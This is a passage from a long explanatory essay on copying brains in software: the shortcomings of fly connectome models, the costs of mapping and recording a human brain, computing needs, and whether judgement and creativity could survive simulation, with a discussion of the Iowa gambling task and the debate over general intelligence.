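Most existing maps of the fly's wiring omit electrical synapses, channels through which current flows directly from one neuron to another. In a real fly, a neuron called the giant fibre drives the motor neuron for jumping partly through such channels. The map shows only 13 chemical synapses between the two, 0.5% of the motor neuron's input, and in Minnick and colleagues' model the signal did not get through. The signal got through when they added a connection equivalent to 104 synapses on each side.

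The software that predicts whether each neuron excites or inhibits others also makes mistakes. In real flies, one pair of large cells inhibits the Kenyon cells and helps keep the Kenyon cells' responses sparse. The software labelled both large cells as excitatory. Correcting this reduced the share of active Kenyon cells from 68% to 42%, which is still far too many.

The models leave out neuromodulators and neuropeptides too. Shiu and colleagues' model wrongly predicted that a cell type called Usnea has no role in extending the proboscis. Blocking a gene in these cells that neurons need to make neuropeptides impaired feeding as much as silencing the cells did, so Usnea probably acts by releasing a peptide. The models also leave out hunger, thirst and arousal, which change how a real fly responds to a taste.

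Real neurons are rarely silent, but neurons in these models stay silent until they receive input. A neuron that works by inhibiting others can't reduce their activity if it is already zero. A real fly turns left partly by shortening the steps of its left legs. When Minnick and colleagues activated the left DNa02 neuron in an otherwise silent network, it excited the left legs instead, which turns the model's body to the right. When they added a little random background activity, the neuron correctly reduced the drive to the left legs, but by slightly less than their threshold for success.

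Finally, a map records the connections at one moment but not how experience changes them. Eon's fly cannot form long-term memories. The aversion in Minnick and colleagues' fly depended on a learning rule that other researchers had worked out from experiments on living flies.

### From flies to people

The fly models give the emulation argument limited support. Crude, identical simulated neurons, connected as measured in the fly, can reproduce specific responses that shuffled networks lack and that no engineer designed. Several failures also had causes that the modellers could find and repair, such as a missing electrical synapse. We would have little reason to expect such simple repairs to work if the fly's abilities depended on something a computer cannot reproduce.

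But these repairs depended on knowing how a real fly behaves. Minnick and colleagues could choose the right strength for their overactive loop because other researchers had counted how many Kenyon cells respond to an odour. They could also connect the network to a body because experiments had shown what particular neurons do. Nobody has comparable measurements for the circuits that let a person follow an argument or understand a joke.

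The successes also mostly involve behaviour that a fly hardly has to learn, such as extending its proboscis towards sugar or escaping from an approaching object. Evolution has built much of this into the wiring. People have to learn language, mathematics and most practical skills, so a map of a human brain would need to capture how decades of experience have changed the strengths of individual synapses. Learning in the fly models is still rudimentary. Park's animals, for example, had adjustable synapses but evolved no detectable ability to associate particular odours with good or bad results.

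A perfect copy of a fly would be strong evidence that copying works, but it would have only a fly's intelligence. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as Minnick and colleagues' model.

Park's result is more encouraging for neuro-inspired design than for emulation. If rewired brains can do equally well after enough tuning, an engineer who is free to train a machine may not need a real brain's exact connections. The evidence so far comes from a heavily compressed fly brain and simple foraging tasks, and the result may not hold for more complex abilities. Someone copying a person has less freedom, because retraining the copy to correct for wiring errors could overwrite the skills and memories it was meant to preserve.

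## What it would take to copy a human brain

To copy a human brain, researchers would have to map its wiring, find out how its neurons respond to one another, and run the resulting model on a computer. Computers can nearly run such a model, at least if its neurons are simple. Mapping the wiring is possible in principle but would cost more than any neuroscience project so far, and it may never be possible to record every neuron in a living human brain.

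### Mapping the wiring

Nearly all existing maps come from electron microscopes. Technicians preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick, and photograph every slice. Software lines up the images and follows each neuron's branches from one slice to the next. People then proofread the result, because the software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or joins two together.

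Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this work cost about $16,500 per neuron for the original worm map and about $100 per neuron in recent larval zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping the human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. That figure is probably too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and more intricate than those of a young fish. Proofreading only the nearby branches of one large mouse neuron's axon takes about 40 hours.

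The largest mouse sample mapped so far is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain, with roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. By January 2025 proofreaders had corrected just over 1,700 of its axons. The largest human sample is about the same size and comes from temporal cortex that surgeons removed from a patient with epilepsy. Software found about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses in it, and the first release included only 104 proofread cells.

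A human brain is about 1,200 cubic centimetres, or 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so the human sample is about 0.00008% of it. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.00007% in their text, which fits a slightly larger brain, but one of their tables gives 0.000001%, which is far too small.

Storage would be another problem. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels, the three-dimensional equivalent of pixels. At two bytes per voxel, that is 2 petabytes, and a whole brain would need 2.4 zettabytes (2.4 million petabytes). The world's total digital storage was an estimated 16 zettabytes in 2025. Existing software can compress such images 128-fold without spoiling the tracing, which would reduce the total to about 19 exabytes (19,000 petabytes), an amount that a few very large data centres could hold.

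Taking the pictures is harder. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging a human brain within a decade would require about 30,000 electron microscopes working in parallel. SYNAPSE, an international X-ray project, already images a cubic millimetre per minute, fast enough to cover a human brain in a little over two years. But its target resolution is 300 nanometres, which shows cells and long-distance connections but not individual synapses. Imaging at 10 nanometres instead would require recording 27,000 times as many voxels.

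### Cheaper ways to make a map

In a summary of their report, Zanichelli and colleagues project that the cost of mapping will fall to about $1 per neuron by 2030, or about $86 billion for a human brain. This projection is bold because the cost has fallen much more slowly so far. It took nearly four decades to drop from $16,500 per neuron, for the 1986 worm map, to $100, halving about every five years. At that pace, it would not reach $1 until about 2060.

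The case for a faster fall rests on three recent methods that Schons describes. In one, expansion microscopy, researchers soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells, enlarging the tissue up to twenty times. An ordinary light microscope can then show details that were too small to see before. Researchers can also stain particular molecules, which electron microscopes mostly miss, so a map made this way could show both where a synapse is and which receptors it has.

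Light microscopes are not yet fast enough to image a whole human brain. One team imaged about a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in 6.5 hours, at a resolution fine enough to trace every neuron. At that rate, one microscope would take about nine months to image a cubic millimetre, and imaging a human brain in ten years would require around 89,000 microscopes.

The second method gives neurons barcodes. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, uses viruses to deliver genes for 18 proteins into brain cells, so that each cell makes its own combination. If each protein is either present or absent, there are 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, possible combinations. When a thin branch disappears in one place and reappears in another, software can match the pieces by their barcodes. In a small piece of mouse hippocampus, this made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single-colour method.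 But using this method on a human brain would require putting the genes into a living person, because dead cells cannot make the proteins.

The third is PATHFINDER, Google's automated tracing system. It generates many ways to assemble the fragments of a neuron, and a second model identifies which has a plausible shape. Zanichelli and colleagues report an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed on high-quality images. Schons puts the new rate at 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. If that is the rate for one person, paid $10 an hour, proofreading a mouse brain would cost about $65 million, and a human brain would take 18 billion hours and cost about $180 billion.

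Faster proofreading also does not reduce the other costs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, proofreading has made up more than 95% of the cost of electron-microscope projects. If proofreading made up 95% of the cost and became 84 times cheaper while other costs stayed the same, the total would fall only 16-fold, from $100 to about $6 per neuron. Reaching $1 per neuron would require much cheaper imaging too.

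Expectations for mapping a mouse brain have changed quickly. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete map would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, and could take 17 years. Schons now thinks five years and $100 million would be enough. But a project led by Harvard planned to spend $33 million on 10 cubic millimetres of mouse hippocampus, and at that price a whole mouse brain would cost about $1.5 billion. The new methods may well be much cheaper, but nobody has yet used them on a whole mammalian brain.

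### Recording a living brain

Researchers have to observe living neurons at work to learn what a wiring map leaves out, but in a large brain they run into physical limits.

Nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once while telling the individual cells apart. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best results cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons. These recordings use calcium imaging, in which a protein glows more brightly when a neuron is active. This method usually takes 1 to 30 images a second, which is too slow to separate the spikes of a fast neuron. Newer proteins respond to voltage directly, and one team has used them to image a quarter to a third of a zebrafish's neurons more than 200 times a second, though only in a single fish.

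Zebrafish larvae are small and transparent, but mouse brains are larger and scatter light so strongly that microscopes can distinguish single cells only in the outer 1 to 1.5 millimetres. The largest mouse recording sampled about a million neurons near the surface, around 1.4% of the total, twice a second.

Even that is out of reach in people, because the method requires genetic modification. Surgeons can insert a fine probe during an operation and record up to about 100 neurons for 10 to 20 minutes. Researchers have used such probes to find single neurons that respond to particular speech sounds or word meanings, but 100 neurons is about one in every 860 million in the brain. The number that researchers can record at once has doubled roughly every five years since the 1950s. At that rate, getting from 100 to 86 billion would take about 30 doublings, or 150 years, even if no physical limit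 slowed progress. Zanichelli and colleagues think complete recordings of a human brain will probably never be possible.

They propose learning from small animals how a neuron's structure determines its behaviour, then using that knowledge to fill in the human map. Some evidence suggests this can work. In one study of mouse cortex, researchers measured the strength of synapses electrically, then examined the same synapses under an electron microscope. The larger ones were reliably stronger. If many other properties are also visible in preserved tissue, a good enough map could replace most of the missing recordings. But human neurons may not follow the same rules as those of a fish or a mouse. Researchers could check some of the rules on living human tissue that surgeons have removed, but not on a whole working brain.

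The missing recordings matter less for judging a finished copy, because anyone could test its intelligence by giving it problems and talking to it, without comparing its neurons with the original's. But if the copy failed, its makers would struggle to find which of its trillions of settings were wrong without those recordings.

### The arithmetic of running the model

For a mouse brain, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 0.3 to 4 million arithmetic operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory for each neuron. The low figures are for point neurons and the high ones for neurons with five compartments. Multiplying by 86 billion gives a first estimate for a human brain running in real time:

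- computation: 2.6 × 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per second;
- memory: 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes.

El Capitan, an American supercomputer, can perform 1.74 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory. On paper, it has about five times the speed and twice the memory that the more detailed version needs.

Zanichelli and colleagues are more cautious about the human brain. They compare what copying it would require with the capacity of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs), which could in theory perform more than 10²⁰ low-precision operations per second. That is about 300 times the upper figure above.

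Much of the difference probably comes from how often the program updates each synapse. Many programs update every synapse every 0.1 milliseconds, even when nothing has happened there. With 100 trillion synapses, that is 10¹⁸ updates a second, each requiring several operations. An event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire four times a second on average, that is 4 × 10¹⁴ updates a second, 2,500 times fewer. The mouse figures are low enough to suggest an event-driven program. Human neurons may also have more synapses than mouse neurons, which would raise the total further.

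Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second for copying a human brain, depending on how much biological detail the copy needs. The estimate here is close to the bottom of that range and leaves out neuromodulation and lasting changes to synapses. If a faithful copy needed the top of the range, El Capitan would be more than 500 billion times too slow.

### Why memory and data links are the bottleneck

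When a simulated spike reaches a synapse, the computer does very little arithmetic. It looks up the strength of the connection and adds a number to the receiving neuron's input. But the data for one neuron's targets is scattered across memory, much of it on other machines, so the processor spends most of its time waiting for it.

Processors now spend more time waiting for data relative to the time they spend computing. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has tripled every two years, while memory speed has risen 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold. At these rates, over a decade, processors become about 240 times faster, memory 10 times and links 5 times.

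*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest brain simulation so far, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, run on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, China. The average message carrying spikes from one process to others was only 357 bytes long. The links between machines approach full speed with packets of several thousand bytes, so sending each message separately would waste more than 95% of their capacity.

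The team's program therefore bundles messages going the same way. It also takes advantage of the time signals take to travel in a brain. If a spike isn't due at its target for another 5 milliseconds of simulated time, the program can send it early while the processors do something else. With these methods, the whole program ran between 1.6 and 3.6 times as fast as it did with standard ones. Even so, it sustained 24.44 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, about 1% of the machines' theoretical maximum.

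Another of the program's memory-saving methods would not work for a copied brain. Feng and colleagues generated their model's synapses at random from statistical rules, so the program need not store them. It can regenerate a neuron's connections from the same starting number whenever the neuron fires. In a test on a small part of the model, this method and a more compact index reduced memory use to 22% of the original. No short formula will reproduce the synapses that a person's experience has shaped, so a copy would have to store them all.

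Neuromorphic chips spend less time waiting for data. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest neuromorphic systems, has 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would take about 75 of these systems to match the number of neurons in a human brain, but nearly 800 to provide 100 trillion synapses.

### The largest simulations so far

In November 2025 a Japanese and American team presented a simulation of a whole mouse cortex, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation has nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations is Changing How We Study the Brain* (2025). Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the project's leaders, told GeekWire that it divides each neuron into hundreds of compartments. He said a second of brain activity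 took at most 32 seconds to simulate, whereas models this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

The team built the model from databases of cell types and connections. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex synapse by synapse, so the model is not an emulation, although the university calls it a "virtual copy" of a mouse cortex in its announcement. In its version of the announcement, the Allen Institute describes the simulated cortex as in a resting state. The model did not control a body, learn anything or solve a problem. Arkhipov said it lacked plasticity, neuromodulators and detailed sensory input, and that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make the model complete or accurate. He also thinks Fugaku could fit a model of a macaque's whole brain, which has about 6 billion neurons.

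Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain use much simpler cells:

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Model of each neuron | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cerebellum, K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | point neuron | resting activity and an eye-movement reflex |
| Human brain, Fudan University | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | point neuron | brain-scan signals |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku | nearly 10 million | 26 billion | hundreds of compartments | resting activity |
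| Human brain, CerebroSim | 86 billion | 100 trillion | point neuron | resting activity, normal and epileptic |

Simulations have become much faster. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which introduced the Fudan model, describes an earlier run on the K computer that took 41 minutes to simulate one second of activity in 1.86 billion neurons. The Fudan model has 46 times as many neurons and takes one to two minutes per simulated second, depending on how often they fire. The cerebellum simulation took almost ten minutes.

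The wiring has improved much less. CerebroSim has twice as many synapses as the Fudan model, but it too infers its connections from coarse brain scans. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because there is too little evidence to set its rules across a whole brain. Their model convincingly shows that a computer can handle 100 trillion synapses, but it gives almost no evidence about whether a brain with the right synapses would think.

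The largest simulations in *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) used 1,024 GPUs and about 230 million neurons. The paper presents a network of 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about the size of the human cortex, as a projection. Reports sometimes overstate such progress, as when Futurism's *Computer Brain* says a European team demonstrated that a network of that size could run on JUPITER, a supercomputer in Germany.

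Markus Diesmann, a member of the team, argues that large networks can do things small ones cannot. That has been true of language models, but those networks learned from enormous amounts of data as they grew. A large network with random, fixed synapses has learned nothing, so size alone is unlikely to make it intelligent.

### Digital twins

Some projects that promise a "digital twin" of the brain fit a model to recordings of brain activity until it predicts new ones, without trying to copy the brain's wiring. In the terms used here, the result is a simulation.

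The Fudan model is partly a twin of this kind. After building the network, its makers adjusted its settings to match its activity to functional MRI scans, which measure changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. The correlation between the model's activity and the scans was above 0.98 in the regions that received input and 0.75 across the whole cortex. The model also predicted, moderately well, how people would rate the emotional content of pictures.

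This is weaker evidence of a faithful copy than it sounds. Each voxel in the scans was a cube 3 millimetres wide, which would contain around two million neurons on average. A vast number of firing patterns among those neurons would produce the same blood-oxygen signal, so the scans cannot show which pattern is right. Feng and colleagues also note that no single technique yet captures spikes, wiring and whole-brain activity.

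Stanford University announced a larger project, the Digital Brain Project, on 2 November 2026. It will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging, collected over five years from roughly 100 people (about 140 hours each), according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The project will use powerful functional MRI scanners and magnetoencephalography, which detects the faint magnetic fields of active neurons. Private donors are funding it, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. The Transmitter reports doubts about whether the project is feasible and how useful it will be.

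If it works, researchers might be able to predict how a person's brain will respond to a film or a disease. But even predicting the scans perfectly would not reveal the underlying synapses.

Twins can be more detailed where better recordings exist. One group trained a network on 900 minutes of activity from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice watching films. The network then predicted how individual neurons would respond to new films. Such predictions are useful for planning experiments on vision, but the network's internal connections were those of a conventional AI model rather than those of a mouse brain.

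### Forecasts and their record

In 2009, Markram promised a simulated human brain within ten years, and he failed to deliver it. This is the best-known forecast whose deadline has passed, but one failure by an unusually confident forecaster is little evidence for judging such forecasts. Goertzel estimated in 2007 that reaching human-level intelligence by copying the brain would take until about 2040, and that date has not arrived.

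Forecasts about tools may have been too pessimistic. The 2023 estimate for the mouse map already looks that way, though no one will know until somebody makes the map. Schons writes that he found brain emulation absurd when he read that estimate. He now finds it plausible that people alive today will see a human brain running on a computer, probably within a few decades.

In most current forecasts, like those the Allen Institute reported, small animal brains are emulated first and human brains a few decades from now. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and a mouse $1 billion or more. They expect a human project to need a CERN-scale coalition of governments, companies and donors, which might form in about a decade or later. Building would start only then, so under their outline,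 too, a human emulation would arrive in the 2040s at the earliest.

The people behind these forecasts overlap heavily, since Arkhipov and Schons both worked on the 2025 report. A "few decades" is best read as how long it could take if the work were funded and every essential detail of the brain could be measured.

Forecasts for human-level AI of any kind are generally earlier than those for copying a brain. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) found that forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing trends centred on the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047, which is 13 years earlier than in the previous survey. These forecasts use different definitions and have a weak record, but AI has recently advanced faster than most people expected. If these forecasts are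 even roughly right, conventional AI will probably reach human-level intelligence before anyone finishes copying a brain.

### Whether AI could shorten the wait

AI has already made copying a brain more feasible, most obviously by automating the tracing of neurons. It could also write faster simulation software, design better microscopes, and find patterns linking a neuron's structure to its behaviour. The last of these might matter most, because it would reduce the need for recordings that nobody can make.

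Physical work is harder to speed up. Suppose copying a human brain would take 30 years, with 10 years of analysis and programming and 20 years of building equipment, imaging tissue and experimenting on animals. If AI made the analysis and programming ten times as fast but didn't speed up the physical work, the project would still take 21 years. If it also made the physical work three times as fast, for example by designing better microscopes and running automated laboratories, the project would take less than 8 years. So the forecasts depend mainly on how much AI can speed up the physical work.

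An AI system that could do most of this work by itself would need the skills of a capable neuroscientist, engineer and project manager. It might not meet the full definition of human-level intelligence, since it could still be poor at comforting a friend or telling a joke, but it would have most of the abilities people want from an artificial brain. Such a system might make it possible to copy a human brain sooner than the forecasts suggest, but the copy might still not be the first machine with human-level intelligence.

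## Whether emotion, creativity and practical sense lie beyond a neural simulation

Sceptics who conclude that a neural simulation cannot reach human-level intelligence must show that analytical ability is only part of human intelligence and that simulated neurons cannot produce some of the rest. Neurologists have good evidence for the first claim from people who could still reason after a brain injury but had lost their judgement. The same injuries cast some doubt on the second claim, because they suggest that judgement also depends on neurons.

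### A clever man who made bad decisions

A patient known as E.V.R. had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reports that he scored perfectly on a difficult card-sorting test and had intact short-term memory. When researchers described a social problem or an ethical dilemma to him, his solutions were about as good as other people's. But in his own life he often decided against his interests and did not learn from the results. *The Somatic Marker Hypothesis and the Possible Functions of the Prefrontal Cortex* (Damasio, Everitt and Bishop, 1996) describes the same pattern in other patients, who do normally on conventional IQ tests but make poor personal and social decisions.

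No laboratory test could detect the problem, so Bechara and colleagues invented one, now known as the Iowa gambling task. A player borrows $2,000 in play money and turns over cards from any of four decks. Each card pays $100 in decks A and B and $50 in decks C and D, but some cards also carry a fine. Ten cards from A or B pay $1,000 and cost $1,250 in fines, while ten from C or D pay $500 and cost $250.

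The game stops after 100 cards, though players do not know this in advance. A player who chose only from A and B would lose $2,500, more than the whole loan, while one who chose only from C and D would gain $2,500. Players have to judge the decks by feel, because the fines are too irregular to add up during the game. Even volunteers with superior memories and IQs, who tried to keep track aloud, could not give the net result for each deck.

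The team compared E.V.R. and six similar patients with 44 healthy people and nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain. The healthy players sampled all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, then moved mostly to C and D. Players with damage elsewhere did just as well, although several had memory problems. E.V.R. and the similar patients kept going back to A and B. After a large fine, they avoided that deck for a few turns, as anyone would, but then returned to it. E.V.R. did no better when he played again over the following months, whereas healthy players improved with practice.

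The neurologist Antonio Damasio, one of the team, explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis, which proposes that experience attaches bodily reactions to the outcomes people expect from their choices, and that these reactions steer them away from bad options. *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy*, a 1997 paper from the same group, added measurements of sweating, based on how well the skin conducts electricity. Before they could explain which decks were risky, healthy players began to choose well and to sweat when about to pick from a risky deck. The patients never developed this advance reaction, although *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* notes that they did react after a win or a loss. Some of them worked out which decks were bad and still chose them.

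### What the card game measures

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that healthy players knew more than they had told the Iowa team, which had asked only open questions such as what they knew about the game. They put those questions to 20 students and gave 20 others a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck, estimate its average result, and name the deck they would choose if they had to stick to one.

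When asked the detailed questions, almost every student who was choosing well could also identify a good deck and justify the choice with figures or reasons. The students reported the best strategy more reliably than they followed it. Maia and McClelland concluded that the way healthy people play can be explained without unconscious bodily signals, though they did not claim to have ruled such signals out.

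They also had a different explanation for the patients, who may learn that decks A and B are good and then be unable to change their behaviour. Both decks look excellent at first. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* lists deck B's first fine as $1,250 on the ninth card, by which time the deck has paid out $900. When two other researchers, Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah, rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer started well, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people.

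Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005) replied in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* that their theory concerns emotional signals, whether or not the person is aware of them. On this view, patients who know which decks are bad and still choose them are the best evidence that knowledge isn't enough to choose well. The researchers added that dropping an old habit requires a "stop" signal, and that this signal is itself emotional.

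The last reply makes the theory hard to refute, because any failure to stop would then count as a failure of emotion. Dunn and Lawrence point out in a critical review that the evidence for somatic markers rests largely on this one game. The two sides disagree about why the patients fail, but both accept that people can keep their scores on intelligence tests and know what they ought to do, yet be unable to do it.

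Studies of other brain injuries support this separation. *Searching for the neural correlates of emotional intelligence*, a review published in January 2026, describes a study of 152 American veterans with brain wounds. Damage to certain areas, including the right orbitofrontal cortex just above the eye, was associated with lower scores on a test of emotional intelligence, even after controlling for cognitive intelligence and personality. In *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage in human prefrontal cortex*, Anderson, Bechara and colleagues studied two adults whose frontal lobes were injured before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities but severely impaired social behaviour.

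Emotional guidance is not always an advantage, however. In *The dark side of emotion in decision-making*, Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara (2005) had people make 20 rounds of investment decisions. In each round, players could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that returned either $2.50 or nothing. The average return on a bet was $1.25, so betting every time was the better choice. Patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion made better decisions than healthy players, who tend to become cautious after losing. A machine without emotional guidance would therefore avoid some human mistakes but make other mistakes.

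### College grades and the general factor

Sternberg's evidence that analysis is only part of intelligence comes from healthy people. *WICS* (Sternberg, Bonney and colleagues, 2012) describes the Rainbow Project, which tested his division of intelligence into analytical, creative and practical abilities. The project gave new tests to 1,013 students at 15 American high schools and colleges and compared the results with the SAT, a standard college admissions exam. It had grades for 793 undergraduates.

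To measure creative ability, the team asked students to caption cartoons and to write stories with titles such as "The Octopus's Sneakers". To measure practical ability, the team asked them how to handle everyday situations. In one video, which Sternberg (2015) describes in *Successful intelligence*, a student asks a professor for a letter of recommendation and gradually realises that the professor does not know who he is. The test-taker must decide what the student should do next.

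Adding the new tests to the SAT roughly doubled the share of the variation in first-year grades that the researchers could predict. The improvement is real but smaller than "doubled" suggests. If the SAT alone accounted for 10% of the variation, its correlation with grades would be √0.10, or about 0.32. Doubling that share to 20% would raise the correlation to about 0.45 and leave 80% of the variation unexplained. The SAT alone is also a weak baseline. When the team entered SAT scores and high-school grades together, only the high-school grades contributed independently, although the new tests still improved the prediction.

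A larger problem is that the tests did not divide neatly into Sternberg's three abilities. The team looked for groups of tests on which the same students tended to do well. The open-ended creative tasks formed one group and the practical situations another. But all the multiple-choice questions fell into a third group, whether they were supposed to measure analytical, creative or practical ability. Sternberg and colleagues accept that test format mattered a great deal. The creative and practical groups might therefore partly reflect skill at writing stories or rating options.

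Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist at the University of Delaware, had already attacked the practical part of the theory. In *Dissecting Practical Intelligence Theory*, Gottfredson (2003) argues that its main empirical claims rest on an "illusion of evidence" and selective reporting of results. She also objects that a few studies of tacit knowledge in five occupations cannot show that practical intelligence predicts success in life as well as general intelligence does. In an earlier article, Gottfredson (1997) argued that general intelligence matters throughout everyday life. Her opponents Grigorenko, Sternberg and colleagues concede in *Academic and practical intelligence* that conventional tests predict performance to some degree in many situations.

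The general intelligence in this dispute is a statistical quantity called g. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and g summarises that tendency. In the simplest version, a person's score on test i is

xᵢ = λᵢg + eᵢ

Here g is the person's level on the general factor, the loading λᵢ measures how strongly the test depends on g, and eᵢ covers everything specific to that test, including luck. If every test has the same spread of scores, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 have a correlation of 0.56.

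This pattern is one of the most reliable findings in psychology, but it does not show that the brain has a single general ability. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that many small, independent abilities could produce the same correlations. Suppose a mind has 1,000 equally important components and each test uses a random 500 of them. Any two tests will share about 250, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. The results would show a strong general factor, even though no component contributes to every test.

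Another limit is that g describes differences between people. Gottfredson describes her subject as human variation in intelligence. If nearly all adults can tell a joke from a threat, that ability will hardly affect the correlations between their test scores, however essential it is. A machine could lack it and still do very well on tests that load highly on g.

So a weaker version of the first claim holds. Sternberg has not shown that people have three separate intelligences, and Gottfredson may well be right that g predicts practical success better than Sternberg's tests of tacit knowledge do. But a high score on analytical tests does not guarantee good judgement, as E.V.R.'s life shows. A high score is even weaker evidence of good judgement in a machine designed by engineers, which may lack whatever makes human abilities go together. That cause is presumably in the human brain, so a copy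 of a brain should have it too.

### What brain injuries imply for simulation

E.V.R. lost his judgement because he lost neurons, so his case, though otherwise useful to the sceptics, does not support the claim that judgement depends on something else. In the Iowa team's 1994 study, injuries elsewhere in the brain did not have the same effect on the card game, so the ability seems to depend on particular tissue with particular connections, which an emulation is supposed to copy.

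This does not prove that the tissue is sufficient. Damage to one part of a system can stop a function that also depends on other parts, and the injured area normally exchanges signals with the heart, gut and skin. But emotion is not a special case, because brain injuries can also destroy the ability to calculate or to understand grammar, and sceptics readily accept that computers can do arithmetic. Anyone who regards practical judgement as beyond simulation needs a reason that does not apply equally to calculation and grammar.

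There is also a simple mathematical model of how people play the card game. The psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and Julie Stout assumed that players keep a running estimate, E, of how good each deck is, and update it after each card from that deck:

new E = old E + a × (v − old E)

Here v is the value of the latest result to the player, and a, between 0 and 1, determines how much that result counts. Each new card from the deck multiplies the influence of older results by 1 − a. If a is 0.1, the $1,250 fine keeps 35% of its original influence after ten more cards. If a is 0.5, it keeps only 0.1%.

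According to Bechara and colleagues, Stout found with this model that patients with ventromedial damage base their choices on the most recent result instead of everything they have experienced. This fits the way they avoid a deck after a fine but soon return to it. The equation does not explain how neurons keep the estimate, and it leaves out most of what people mean by emotion. But it weakens the argument that no program could have the ability these patients lack.

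### Between focus and free association

Gelernter's low-focus thought is harder to pin down than a card game, but neuroscientists know a fair amount about the changes he describes, which involve chemistry as well as wiring. In REM sleep, when the most vivid dreams occur, the cells that release serotonin and those that release noradrenaline almost stop firing, while acetylcholine, another neuromodulator, returns to roughly its waking level. Parts of the frontal lobes used for planning also become less active. A dreaming brain therefore has the same connections as a waking one but uses them under different chemical conditions.

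Modellers often represent some of these effects as a change in gain, which is how sharply a neuron or network responds to differences between its inputs. Suppose a thought can lead to several others, and the chance of each is proportional to

exp(g × s)

where s is the strength of the association and g now stands for gain, not general intelligence. A summer's day might lead to the weather (strength 3), a holiday (2) or a loved one (1). With a gain of 2, the chances are 87%, 12% and 2%. If the gain falls to 0.5, they become 51%, 31% and 19%. The least obvious association is now about twelve times as likely, although none of the connections has changed.

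Language models already have such a setting, called temperature, which is the inverse of gain. Raising it makes their word choices less predictable, but this is only part of what Gelernter wants from the "focus" knob he describes in First Things. He compares an emotion to a massive object bending a comet's path, with one mood drawing a whole series of thoughts towards it. Raising the temperature only scatters the thoughts. To produce Gelernter's effect, a model would also need lasting states, such as moods, that strengthen some associations and weaken others.

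Two sleep experiments suggest that low focus can help people have ideas, but their results differ on when. In *Sleep Onset Is a Creative Sweet Spot* (2021), Lacaux and colleagues gave 103 people a tedious number task with a hidden shortcut, then let them rest for 20 minutes in a dark room. Among those who had not already found the shortcut, 83% of the people who spent at least 15 seconds in the lightest stage of sleep found it afterwards, compared with 30% of those who stayed awake and 14% of those who slept more deeply.

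That is close to what Gelernter would predict. But *N2 Sleep Promotes the Occurrence of 'Aha' Moments in a Perceptual Insight Task* (Löwe and colleagues, 2025) used a different problem with a hidden shortcut and found the advantage in the next, deeper stage. Of the people who reached that stage during a nap, 86% found the shortcut, compared with 64% of those who slept only lightly and 56% of those who stayed awake. The groups in both experiments were small, and nobody could assign people to a stage of sleep. A short sleep probably helps with some problems, but it is too early to link creativity to a particular stage of falling asleep.

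A set of brain regions called the default network is active when people daydream, remember their past or imagine the future. It often quietens when they concentrate on an outside task, while a second set, the executive network, becomes more active. Creativity seems to involve both networks, not just low focus. Beaty and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Prediction of Individual Creative Ability from Brain Functional Connectivity*, scanned 163 people while they thought of unusual uses for everyday objects. The people with the most original ideas had stronger links among these two networks and a third that helps the brain switch between them.

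This is a correlation, and it may not extend to poetry, but it fits the objection that creative people can concentrate hard while they search for ideas. Free association may supply ideas that focused thought then selects and improves, and this process would be hard to place at any single point on Gelernter's spectrum.

### Neuromodulators in brain models

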